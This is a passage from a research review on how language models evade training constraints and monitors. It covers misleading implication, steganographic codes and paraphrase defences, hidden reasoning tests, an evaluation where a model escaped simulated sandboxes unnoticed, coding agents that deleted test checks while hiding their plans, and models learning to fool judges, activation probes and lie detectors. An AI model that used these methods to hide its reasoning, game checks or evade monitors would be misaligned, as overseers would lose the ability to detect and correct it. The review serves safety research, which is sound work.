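Paltering also became more harmful after training. The researchers scored each outcome at −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. With other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower afterwards. Unverified claims were about as harmful after training as before, at 0.58 and 0.53. These figures come from a regression, so they show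 associations and may not isolate the effect of paltering.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes training the models on feedback from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The larger model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. Training on its immediate preferences raised satisfaction but lowered the value of the purchases. When the simulated customer was told, before choosing, whether the product met its requirement, satisfaction and value both rose. The shop results therefore show what can happen when a model is trained on judgments made before the consequences are known. They come from two small models, with seven and eight billion parameters.

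Measurements of paltering are also uncertain. When ten people judged each of 30 replies, their agreement scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority on 70% of the replies, including all of those where at least 80% of the people agreed, so it may be reliable in clear cases. In a second study, people accepted the judge's verdicts on paltering 92% of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably influenced them. We would expect low agreement if implicatures are often an open list of possibilities, and it suggests that developers would struggle to write a precise rule against implicatures.

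Plain falsehoods also became more common. When the product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the larger of the two models claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% afterwards. The training did not penalise false statements in particular, so it did not specifically favour replacing them with misleading true ones.

### Whether a ban causes implication

In the secret-word experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained models on examples of hints, and the trained models could convey a word by hinting. Liang and colleagues found that feedback training increased misleading implication in two small models with a simulated judge. Neither study tested whether banning a concept makes a model imply it, because Cywiński and colleagues trained their models to hint and Liang and colleagues did not ban any concept.

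Another of Liang and colleagues' experiments comes a little closer. They told models to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with interests of its own. This raised paltering by 9.7% in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with similar increases in the other models tested. A shop that forbids its assistant to mention a fault creates the same kind of conflict. However, the instruction did not prohibit any subject, and it also made unsupported claims more common, so the result does not show models turning to implication because they can't speak plainly.

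Ramnauth and Scassellati banned concepts, but they measured how similar the texts were in meaning to the banned concept, not what a reader would infer. A text about chopping boards is related to knives whether or not it suggests that anyone has a knife. The Taboo experiment tested what readers inferred, but its models were trying to convey the target word.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the shop's assistant on the same tasks and penalising only one copy for stating faults. Each copy would answer questions about products with and without faults, and people who saw only the conversations would estimate how likely each product was to be faulty. If the penalty leads the assistant to imply faults, the penalised copy should produce more replies that state no fault but still make readers suspect one, mainly when the product is faulty. If readers instead became more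 confident in the faulty products, the penalty would have made the assistant more misleading.

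## Steganography: hidden codes and whether models can use them

A customer can understand a hint about the blender's motor by reasoning from what the assistant said, and so can a well-informed monitor. A hidden code relies instead on a decoding rule shared by the sender and the reader. Anyone without the rule, including the monitor, sees an ordinary text about something else and cannot infer the message from it.

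A euphemism such as "best for occasional use" still conveys the fault through the ordinary meaning of its words. In a hidden code, that meaning plays no part in conveying the fault. For example, the assistant might choose between two equally natural ways to open a reply to signal whether the product is faulty, and only the staff would know what the choice meant. The letter codes in the coin task were not hidden in this sense.

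### When a monitor cannot detect a message

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) defines mathematically what makes a hidden code secure. It starts with the prisoners' problem, in which Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape, but a warden, Eve, reads everything they send each other. If she sees any sign of a hidden message, she will move them to a high-security prison. Eve may know everything about their method except a secret key that Alice and Bob share.

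For Cachin, Eve faces a statistical test. Ordinary messages follow one probability distribution, P_C, and messages that carry something hidden follow another, P_S. He measures security by the divergence between them:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = sum over all messages x of P_C(x) · log2(P_C(x)/P_S(x))

This is the KL divergence also used to measure how far a trained model has moved from its starting policy, expressed here in bits. A system is ε-secure if the divergence is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

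A code can carry one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. The shop's assistant normally opens half its replies with "Certainly" and half with "Of course". Under the code, "Of course" means the product is faulty.

| Replies | "Certainly" | "Of course" | Divergence from ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 50% | – |
| Coded, half the products faulty | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Coded, one product in ten faulty | 90% | 10% | 0.74 bits |

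The last figure is 0.5 · log2(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log2(0.5/0.1). If half the products are faulty, a monitor that sees only the opening words can do no better than guess, however capable it is. If one in ten is faulty, a single reply reveals little, but the evidence accumulates over many replies. A monitor could flag an assistant whenever five or fewer of its 20 replies open with "Of course". This rule would wrongly flag an ordinary assistant about 2% of the time and miss the coded one about 1% of the time.

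The definition assumes that Eve doesn't already know the message. A monitor with the product file could break even the code with zero divergence, because "Of course" would open every reply about a faulty product. An ordinary assistant would open ten such replies in a row with "Of course" only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Cachin also warns that the definition depends on an accurate description of ordinary text. The one-time pad, a cipher, makes any message look like random bits. It is perfectly secure by his definition if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but he points out that no warden would allow them to do so. Developers have a related problem with language models. They can sample a model's text before training to learn what is ordinary for it, but training also changes its style for harmless reasons, so a shift in wording doesn't prove that the model is using a code.

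### An image network that hid data

CycleGAN learns to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs.

F and G were trained to produce images that two other networks, called discriminators, would classify as real, while the discriminators learned to tell real images from generated ones. A photograph x that F turned into a map and G turned back into a photograph also had to come out unchanged, so training reduced the difference between G(F(x)) and x. The same applied to maps turned into photographs and back.

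These requirements conflict, because a map omits most of what a photograph shows. Photographs with different roof colours or trees in different places can correspond to the same map, so G couldn't have rebuilt the right photograph from an ordinary map. Yet the rebuilt photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one case, G restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed solid grey there.

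When Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast, areas of the map that had looked blank showed more fine variation than a genuine map. Adding fine-grained noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too small to see, damaged the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise did little harm, which suggests that most of the information lay in a faint, fine pattern rather than in the visible map.

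The discriminators effectively served as monitors, and they failed to detect the hidden pattern. The pattern was not perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, since a simple contrast filter exposed it.

The training method made this code easy for the networks to find. Training calculates how a tiny change to each of a network's internal numbers would affect the error, then adjusts those numbers to reduce the error. In CycleGAN, this calculation ran backwards from the rebuilt photograph through G and the map into F. This gave F exact information about which faint marks would help G, while G became more sensitive to those marks. Chu and colleagues found that, as training went on, smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, and they describe G as cooperating.

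Pixels also vary almost continuously, so a slightly better code gave a slightly smaller error, and training could improve the code gradually without having to find a complete scheme by chance. Reinforcement learning on text gives less guidance, because a language model chooses whole tokens and often receives a single score for the entire answer. The score doesn't show which other word would have been more useful to a later step. This may be why the reward in the coin task often stayed flat until the model happened to find a substitute.

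Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra image channel in which the networks could store the missing detail openly. Training would then put less pressure on the networks to hide it.

### How much gets through a paraphrase

Rewording a text can disrupt a code that depends on the choice between equivalent wordings. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how well this works, using models from that year.

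They first showed that a hidden code could help a model. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched a user's views, which it had to infer from a biography through several steps of reasoning. The model matched the user's views 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% of the time after they taught it to record an intermediate result in innocuous wording. A control model that used the same wordings at random did no better than answering directly, so the improvement came from the information in the wording.

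They then tested the defence by having one program hide a random string of bits in an answer, a second model paraphrase the answer, and a decoder try to recover the string. The test was demanding because the programs that hid the bits could use methods that a language model might be unable to carry out alone. The paraphraser was usually weaker than the writer, with GPT-3.5-Turbo rewording GPT-4's answers, because a strong paraphraser might understand the hidden message and preserve it.

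Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity, the average number of hidden bits that get through, as

C = n − f · log2(1/f) − (1 − f) · log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is how often the decoder recovers all of it. If the decoder recovers a 30-bit message 5% of the time, C is about 1.2 bits. The formula treats every imperfect recovery as a total loss, so it gives a low estimate, but two other ways of estimating capacity led to similar results.

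Paraphrasing almost always reduced capacity to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. For comparison, a small model's answers to general instructions contained about 783 bits of free choice in 1,274 characters. A perfectly secure code can't carry more than that, because its text must be exactly as varied as ordinary text. Three bits per kilobyte is about 0.5% of that limit.

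Roger and Greenblatt conclude that this would make hidden reasoning mostly useless, which is plausible for a long calculation. But some messages need only a few bits. One bit can convey whether the blender is faulty, and three can identify one of eight options.

Paraphrasing preserved most of the quality of answers to mathematics questions but lowered performance on general instructions by 8%. At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's answers added only 5% to the cost, but it made users wait about 50% longer.

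A weak paraphraser can also leave a hidden code in place because it can't replace the choices that carry the code. When a strong model illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, the paraphraser may not be able to think of another. In a computer program, it may not know whether it can safely swap two instructions. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices so that the strong model has to use the standard example.

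### Why euphemisms survive rewording

A paraphraser is meant to change the words and keep the meaning, so it removes a message carried only by word choice. If the paraphraser treats "Certainly" and "Of course" as synonyms, it may write either one, and the staff can no longer tell which products are faulty.

By contrast, a good paraphrase of "best for occasional use" might be "suited to infrequent use", which warns the customer just as well. Most implicatures also survive paraphrase because they depend on what is said rather than on the exact wording, a property Grice called nondetachability.

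An arbitrary code word is more fragile. If the staff have agreed that "classic" means faulty, a paraphraser that changes "classic" to "traditional" removes the message.

The paraphraser's instructions also matter. In one version of Roger and Greenblatt's defence, the paraphraser saw the question and kept only the information relevant to it. If a customer asked about the motor and the reply praised the lid, the paraphraser might delete the praise and leave almost nothing. The customer could then no longer infer anything from the praise, though a nearly empty reply might also seem suspicious.

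Paraphrasing is therefore a poor defence against most of the substitutions in the earlier sections. The multiplication model's "times" would survive as "multiplied by".

### Hiding reasoning on request

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether newer models could reason in a hidden code if given one. Each model had to answer a harmless question while solving an unrelated problem, such as a sum or a maze, and hide its working for that problem in the answer.

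Karpov chose problems that each model could solve with visible reasoning but not by answering directly, because a hidden code could help only on those problems. A hidden solution counted as a success only if it was correct and went undetected by the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered directly and when it first wrote 400 full stops, which give it extra computation without letting it write down any reasoning.

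Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 problems in each, the success rate never exceeded 11% and was usually zero. Karpov also counted the problems a model solved under only one of two conditions.

| Model | Solved only with the hidden code | Solved only with full stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
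| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

All five models did worse when told to hide their working than when told to write full stops, although the gap for GPT-5.4-mini could be chance. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, while others used the code but got the problem wrong.

Models did better when they only had to hide a sequence that Karpov gave them and did not also have to do the calculation. This fits the distinction that Schulz and colleagues drew between steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 hid eight single digits without an error, and the monitor did not notice sequences of this kind. No model hid 16 or more digits perfectly. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, while some newer GPT models scored lower because they refused more often.

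### Controlling the reasoning text

A model that can't control its reasoning text is unlikely to hide a code in it on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this control with CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a problem from an existing test with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain relevant words or using only lower-case letters.

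The 13 models followed the instruction in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They had often understood it, because many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but continued. Telling them that someone was monitoring the reasoning raised the scores only slightly. These rates are far below the 91% of Taboo descriptions that avoided the forbidden words under instruction, although the tasks and models differed. An instruction that controls a model's answers may therefore have little effect on its reasoning.

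Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further training reduced it. In one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. OpenAI acknowledges that following a user's instructions is only a stand-in for whether a model with bad aims could shape its reasoning to evade a monitor.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on its tests of new models, found that by December many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly instructed to leave the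 content out, and the report gives no figures for how often they do this in ordinary use.

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether models could hide their actions. They told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results are evidence about avoiding detection in general, since an agent can act inconspicuously without using a code.

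The evidence on training has become more mixed. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, whereas control had decreased in the OLMo run. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on the model or on what it is trained on. The OLMo run used only mathematics, which gives a model little practice in following instructions about style.

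### Codes that arise in training

In all these tests, someone asked the model to hide or omit something, so the results show what a model can do but not whether training would lead it to invent a code unasked. CycleGAN did develop a code unasked, and a language model might do the same even if it failed Karpov's test.

Roger and Greenblatt argue that training might favour hidden codes, because it rewards correct answers but may penalise reasoning steps that are too long or that users dislike. A model that learns from its own outputs can also acquire habits that are rare in human writing, if it produces them often enough for training to reinforce them.

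That last condition is hard to meet. Varying the wording with a hidden result and using that wording in later steps bring no benefit separately, so both have to appear together. Even when Roger and Greenblatt gave GPT-3.5-Turbo 2,000 worked examples of a code, it failed to learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs.

Anchoring to the starting policy adds another obstacle, and the formula for anchored training gives its size. Suppose a model could word a step in two equally likely ways and learns to choose between them according to a result it has worked out from the prompt. Each bit hidden this way adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence from the starting policy. With β = 0.2, the penalty for hiding a ten-bit result is about 1.4, which is more than the reward for a correct answer in most of the experiments above. With β = 0.001, the penalty is only about 0.007. A strong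 anchor would therefore discourage long hidden calculations, but the weak anchors developers often use would barely affect them.

A model may also not need a code if it can solve the problem without writing out its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes can. However, the same ability could make hidden codes easier to use on harder problems, because a model that can work out more internally has less to encode in the text.

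## Constraints that check meaning: model judges and activation probes

Model judges and probes should catch many of the rewordings that get past a word list, such as writing "times" instead of an asterisk. But a model can still leave the incriminating step out of its text or surround it with reassuring material. It can also evade a probe by changing its activations.

### Penalising thoughts about cheating

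In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a coding agent to repair small codebases. The agent wrote out its reasoning, viewed and edited files, and earned a reward if all the unit tests (short programs that check parts of the code) passed at the end. It could edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests.

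Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more often and openly planned to do so in its reasoning. Halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that saw only the reasoning caught almost all of the cheating. Baker and colleagues then trained another agent, which earned the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning.

The penalty partly worked, since this agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the share of cheating the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

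In a related test, the researchers sampled up to 32 solutions per task and kept the first one that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among the penalised agent's accepted solutions, while the unpenalised agent's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, the unpenalised agent often couldn't produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, because it kept stating its plan to cheat. Using the monitor only as a filter, without a penalty, kept the monitor effective but left many tasks without an answer.

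A developer could stop training before the hidden cheating begins, but only if they had another way to measure cheating. Baker and colleagues could measure it because they had built the loophole themselves.

The penalised agent doesn't seem to have needed a code. In one example, it reasoned at length about why a counter might be increasing at the wrong moment, mentioned only in passing that the test could be adapted, and then deleted the check from the test. This fits the earlier prediction that a model will stay silent about its cheating if it can cheat without discussing it. Deleting a check takes one line, and Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder without explicit reasoning.

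Their monitor also had access only to the reasoning. With access to the edited test, it might well have detected the deletion. When the same researchers were training a more advanced model, a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% for a monitor with access only to the actions.

When a monitor fails, the text may contain the relevant information in a form the monitor can't interpret, or it may not contain the information at all. Baker and colleagues point out that if another monitor succeeds on the same text, the information must be there. If every monitor fails, we still can't be sure it is missing.

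OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the reasoning of advanced models. A company that wants to show customers a presentable version of the reasoning can have a separate model summarise it.

OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded some reasoning, because some of the models that scored answers during training could also see the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's account of the incident. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

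Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed that the accident had probably done little damage, but noted that a general measure could miss a rare change. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood also warned that company training runs are so large that even a tiny affected fraction may involve more training than most published experiments on the subject.

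### Training against a judge

Wong and colleagues studied penalties on answers in Qwen3-4B with written reasoning turned off, so their experiment does not test whether such penalties alter reasoning. They used three tasks with flawed rewards and trained with ten random seeds per condition.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the model learned without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | The model can overwrite the function that runs the tests | To submit wrong solutions with tests that pass them |
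| Medical advice | A wrong answer gets half credit if it agrees with the patient | To accept the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Short biographies | The number of factual claims counts double | To invent dates, names and places |

In the main programming experiment, the judge was a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. Its instructions described reward hacking in general terms without mentioning the loophole. They also included a warning that comments and explanations might be unreliable and a direction to assess what the code did. Even so, most of the training runs ended in hacking.

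Another model then searched the answers for features associated with the judge's mistakes. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks from unmonitored runs and 29% of hacks from runs with the judge. The share with labeled printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly less likely to catch hacks with these features.

The associations were very weak. The correlation between explanation blocks and the judge's accuracy was −0.033, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect negative one. The presence of an explanation therefore accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in whether the judge was right, though with thousands of answers, a relationship this small can still be statistically significant. Explanations may have helped some hacks get past the judge, but they can't account for most of its failures. They also appeared in 16% of answers from runs without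 the loophole, so some of the increase could be an ordinary change in style.

The judge was more accurate on hacks with a comment admitting that the code was incomplete, inefficient or broken, and this association was stronger, with a correlation of 0.17. The model included such comments in 42% of its hacks in unmonitored runs, but in only 6% under the judge's penalty. This resembles the coding agent's silence about its plans, since both models dropped text that helped the monitor.

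Answers that misled the judge used in training often misled other judges too, so replacing the judge after training would not have solved the problem. In three of the runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same outputs.

More capable judges held up better during training, although all the judges had performed similarly on a fixed set of answers beforehand. The model solved 19.4% of problems honestly after training with GLM 5.1 as judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen but made GLM less accurate.

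### Training against a probe

A model can evade a probe by choosing text that the probe already misjudges, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. It can also change how it represents the same text internally, which they call representation evasion.

To separate the two, they gave each answer to both the original model and the trained one, then ran the same probe on each model's activations. If the original model's activations also get a low score, the text itself falls in a blind spot of the probe. If only the trained model's activations score low, its representations have shifted. They define representation drift as the difference between the two scores.

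In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe already failed to detect. Its representations shifted later, once hacking had become common. A test at the end of training would find both kinds of evasion but not show which came first.

The shift occurred mostly near the penalized layer. Wong and colleagues trained probes at five of the model's 36 layers but applied the penalty only at layer 22. Scores fell at layers 18 and 22, stayed steady at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. Probes at layers the penalty doesn't use might therefore reveal that a model is adapting to the monitor.

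The original probe was trained on general examples of deception. The researchers also trained one on actual hacks from three unmonitored runs. This second probe suppressed hacking when they repeated those three runs with the penalty, and also in seven new runs. The model's representations didn't drift in the repeated runs, but in the new runs they shifted about as much as they had under the general probe. The model was learning to evade the probe there, even though its behaviour looked good.

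In another run, the researchers lowered a probe's threshold so far that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them innocent. The model never learned to hack, but its representations changed until the flags almost stopped. When the researchers then showed the model hacks written by other models, the same probe caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. This loss could not be seen from the falling number of flags, which is one reason that low monitor scores are poor evidence of good behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) makes this point in its title.

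### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made random mistakes, by flipping the correct labels at random so that each monitor was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat the real judge and probe at both preventing hacking and preserving honest performance, even where the real monitors had been more accurate before training.

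In the programming task, code that runs earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3, while a flag costs 3. A hack therefore earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. Against the 90% monitor, its average reward is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

When hacking took off, an honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time. If the monitor wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, their average reward is

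0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

An honest attempt is therefore the better choice on average. The table shows the same calculation for the other monitors, using detection rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest attempts flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
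| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| General probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

The judge did no better in training than the 70% simulation, although these figures suggest that it should have. The judge catches almost as many hacks and flags far fewer honest answers, which leaves hacking with hardly any advantage.

The table assumes that every hack has the same chance of being caught. This is true of the simulated monitors because their errors are random. Rewriting a hack doesn't change its chance of being caught, so there is no unblocked wording nearby for training to find. The real judge misses some kinds of hack more often than others, so training can move the model towards those kinds. As it does, the average reward for hacking rises from 1.48 towards 3.5.

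The calculation also gives the accuracy that a monitor with random errors would need. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, they earn more than hacks when the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2. This threshold is 82.5% at a success rate of 35% and about 76% at 49%, so a less accurate monitor is enough when the task is easier.

Wong and colleagues made the task set easier by replacing some of the programming problems, which raised the share the untrained model could solve from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, hacking became dominant in 60% of runs on the easier set and in all runs on the standard set. Doubling the training length on the easier set hardly changed the result.

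### How strong the penalty should be

A weak penalty may not be worth evading. If the penalty for a flag is only half the reward for a correct solution, a hack that the monitor always catches still gets 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages 1.55 even if the monitor never flags it. In the experiments with weak penalties, the model did learn to hack without first learning to evade the monitor, and it occasionally lost reward as a result.

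Stronger penalties gave the monitor more weight in the training reward. Wong and colleagues measured this weight by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 training steps by the average of the other rewards. When this ratio was higher, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but representations shifted further away from the probe.

At the strongest setting, the penalty rose with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of these runs, the model gave up on the problems, sometimes writing short programs that ran but did nothing useful, such as one that printed a greeting. These programs earned little reward but got very low probe scores. A model can avoid a word penalty in much the same way, by writing almost no reasoning.

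Developers can also discard the flagged answers so that the model learns nothing from them. With a probe, this prevented any shift in representations, because evading the probe earns no extra reward. However, the model still learned hacks that the probe missed. With a judge, discarding answers brought no benefit.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to filter out every successful hack, hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The filter kept answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem correctly. Those answers earned full reward, so the model kept learning to overwrite tests.

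They applied these lessons to the other two tasks by lowering the monitors' thresholds, using easier examples, and either choosing a stronger judge or discarding answers flagged by the probe. In the medical task, both methods reduced the model's agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. At the threshold used, the probe flagged 48% of innocent replies in a test.

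In the biographies, the improved judge stopped the hacking. A fact-checking model could support 32% of the claims when this judge was used, compared with 11% without a monitor and 23% before training. The improved probe helped only slightly. It had caught 68% of the invented biographies in its test set but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

These results are encouraging for model judges, but they come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. A developer who doesn't know the loophole can't easily tell whether a lower threshold is removing bad behaviour or teaching the model to avoid the monitor.

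### When training against a probe produces honesty

Wong and colleagues also discuss an earlier study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), which trained models against probes for deception. They say it found that such training can lead to honesty or to evasion. The models' representations shifted when the training program adjusted the models directly to lower the probe's score. This gives a model exact information about which internal changes will lower the score, as it did for CycleGAN's networks.

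Contrary to the earlier study, Wong and colleagues found that ordinary penalties, which affect the model only through its total reward, were enough to shift its representations. They also used no prompts or extra training to encourage hacking, which they say earlier studies of this kind needed.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports a separate experiment that gives more detail on what leads to honesty or evasion. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a model answers a question from information in its prompt. In one example, a finance chief asks an entertainment app whether anything unusual has happened. The app's log shows that it recommended unsuitable content to children. One reply admits this and the other denies it. They count a reply as deceptive only if the prompt directly contradicts it.

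They trained a detector on the model's activations and used it to label pairs of replies. A lie that the detector missed scored 2, the truth scored 1, and a lie that it caught scored −1. These scores represent a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasant lie unless the detector warns them. A second model learned to predict these preferences and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

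If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average value of a lie is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

An average lie is worth less than the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. At a detection rate of 70%, for example, it is worth −0.1. Yet when the rate fell below roughly 70–75%, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of their replies. These models had learned which lies the detector missed, so their lies were worth more than the average.

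The same method produced honest models at higher detection rates. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's replies were deceptive, compared with 93% when it caught 57%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the better detector left too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn from. When they gave the trained model a more accurate reward signal, it generally lied more. Honesty at a given detection rate may therefore depend partly on the reward model failing to learn the detector's weaknesses.

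The model's ability to experiment during training also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from fixed pairs of replies instead of generating new ones during training, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. A model trained this way can learn that reviewers like certain lies, but it can't try many versions of a lie to see which ones the detector misses.

A strong anchor to an honest starting model also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception approached zero as the anchor strength β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of replies were lies that escaped detection, and at β = 0.001 the replies all followed one vague, hedging template. These results agree with the formula for anchored training. The anchor made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

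Cundy and Gleave ran their detector on the original model's activations, so their trained models could evade it only by changing the text they wrote. Many of the resulting lies scored just below the threshold used in training but well above honest replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

They are unsure how these results carry over to larger models. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but a larger reward model might learn their weaknesses from fewer examples. Strong anchors may also be impractical in large-scale training.

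### Penalties that change during training

If the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is right, a ban will always lag behind a capable search. But the lag may do little harm if developers can add rules quickly enough. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tested this with a method called Dynalize in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

Researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients and, separately, to write short stories. The reward came from an imperfect model of human preferences. In the counselling task, training on this reward alone kept raising the reward, but the conversations eventually got worse, according to an outside test. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In the story task, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

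Every five training steps under Dynalize, another language model checked 32 recent answers for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage. It could add one new penalty each time. A judge then checked every answer against all active penalties and subtracted 0.5 for each that applied. The system dropped a penalty when no answer in a training step triggered it.

It found 20 habits in the counselling task. The table gives the ones that Baldo and colleagues single out.

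| What happened after the penalty | Habits |
|---|---|
| Became much rarer but never disappeared | Telling patients what they had realised before they said so; asking several questions at once; opening with conversational filler |
| Disappeared within a few training steps | Inserting asides between dashes; explaining why a technique works; promising that an exercise won't be a burden; giving a long explanation before a suggestion; repeatedly reassuring patients that they needn't do it perfectly |

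The habits that persisted were among the most common when the system found them, more common than those that vanished. In new conversations, replies showed on average more than four of the 20 habits after ordinary training and fewer than two after Dynalize.

The outside test, which rated simulated conversations from 1 to 6, gives some assurance that the model wasn't just misleading the judge. Late in training, the average was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 without it, and two other judge models also preferred the Dynalize conversations. The largest improvement was on a scale for natural, unformulaic language. Story scores also improved, from 56.0 to 60.8 out of 100.

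The lag persisted. Replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as quickly under Dynalize until a penalty explicitly covered them. In the story task, the system dropped a penalty for excessive length and later had to restore it.

Some habits may also have returned in a new form. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations the patient didn't ask for, and the system added them at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The model may have moved from one kind of explanation to another each time, or the system may have described much the same habit five times, although it was supposed to reject duplicates. We can't tell which from the list of penalties alone.

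Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward. They added about 15,000 examples of the discovered habits to its training data, then trained a new counselling model on the corrected reward. The outside scores again rose and then fell, and the new model's habits were mostly different. Fixing known weaknesses once was not enough, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

Dynalize is good evidence that penalties can keep up with visible habits of style. But these habits are relatively easy to give up, because a counsellor can usually reply just as well without "Okay". The coding agent could not give up cheating as easily, because it would then have had to solve the problem honestly. Dynalize also can't penalise a habit until it has appeared in several answers, which is acceptable for "Okay" but much less so for a rare and dangerous action. If the model stops mentioning a behaviour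 but continues it, a system that checks only the text may not detect it.

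## Language that changes without being penalised: drift and spillover

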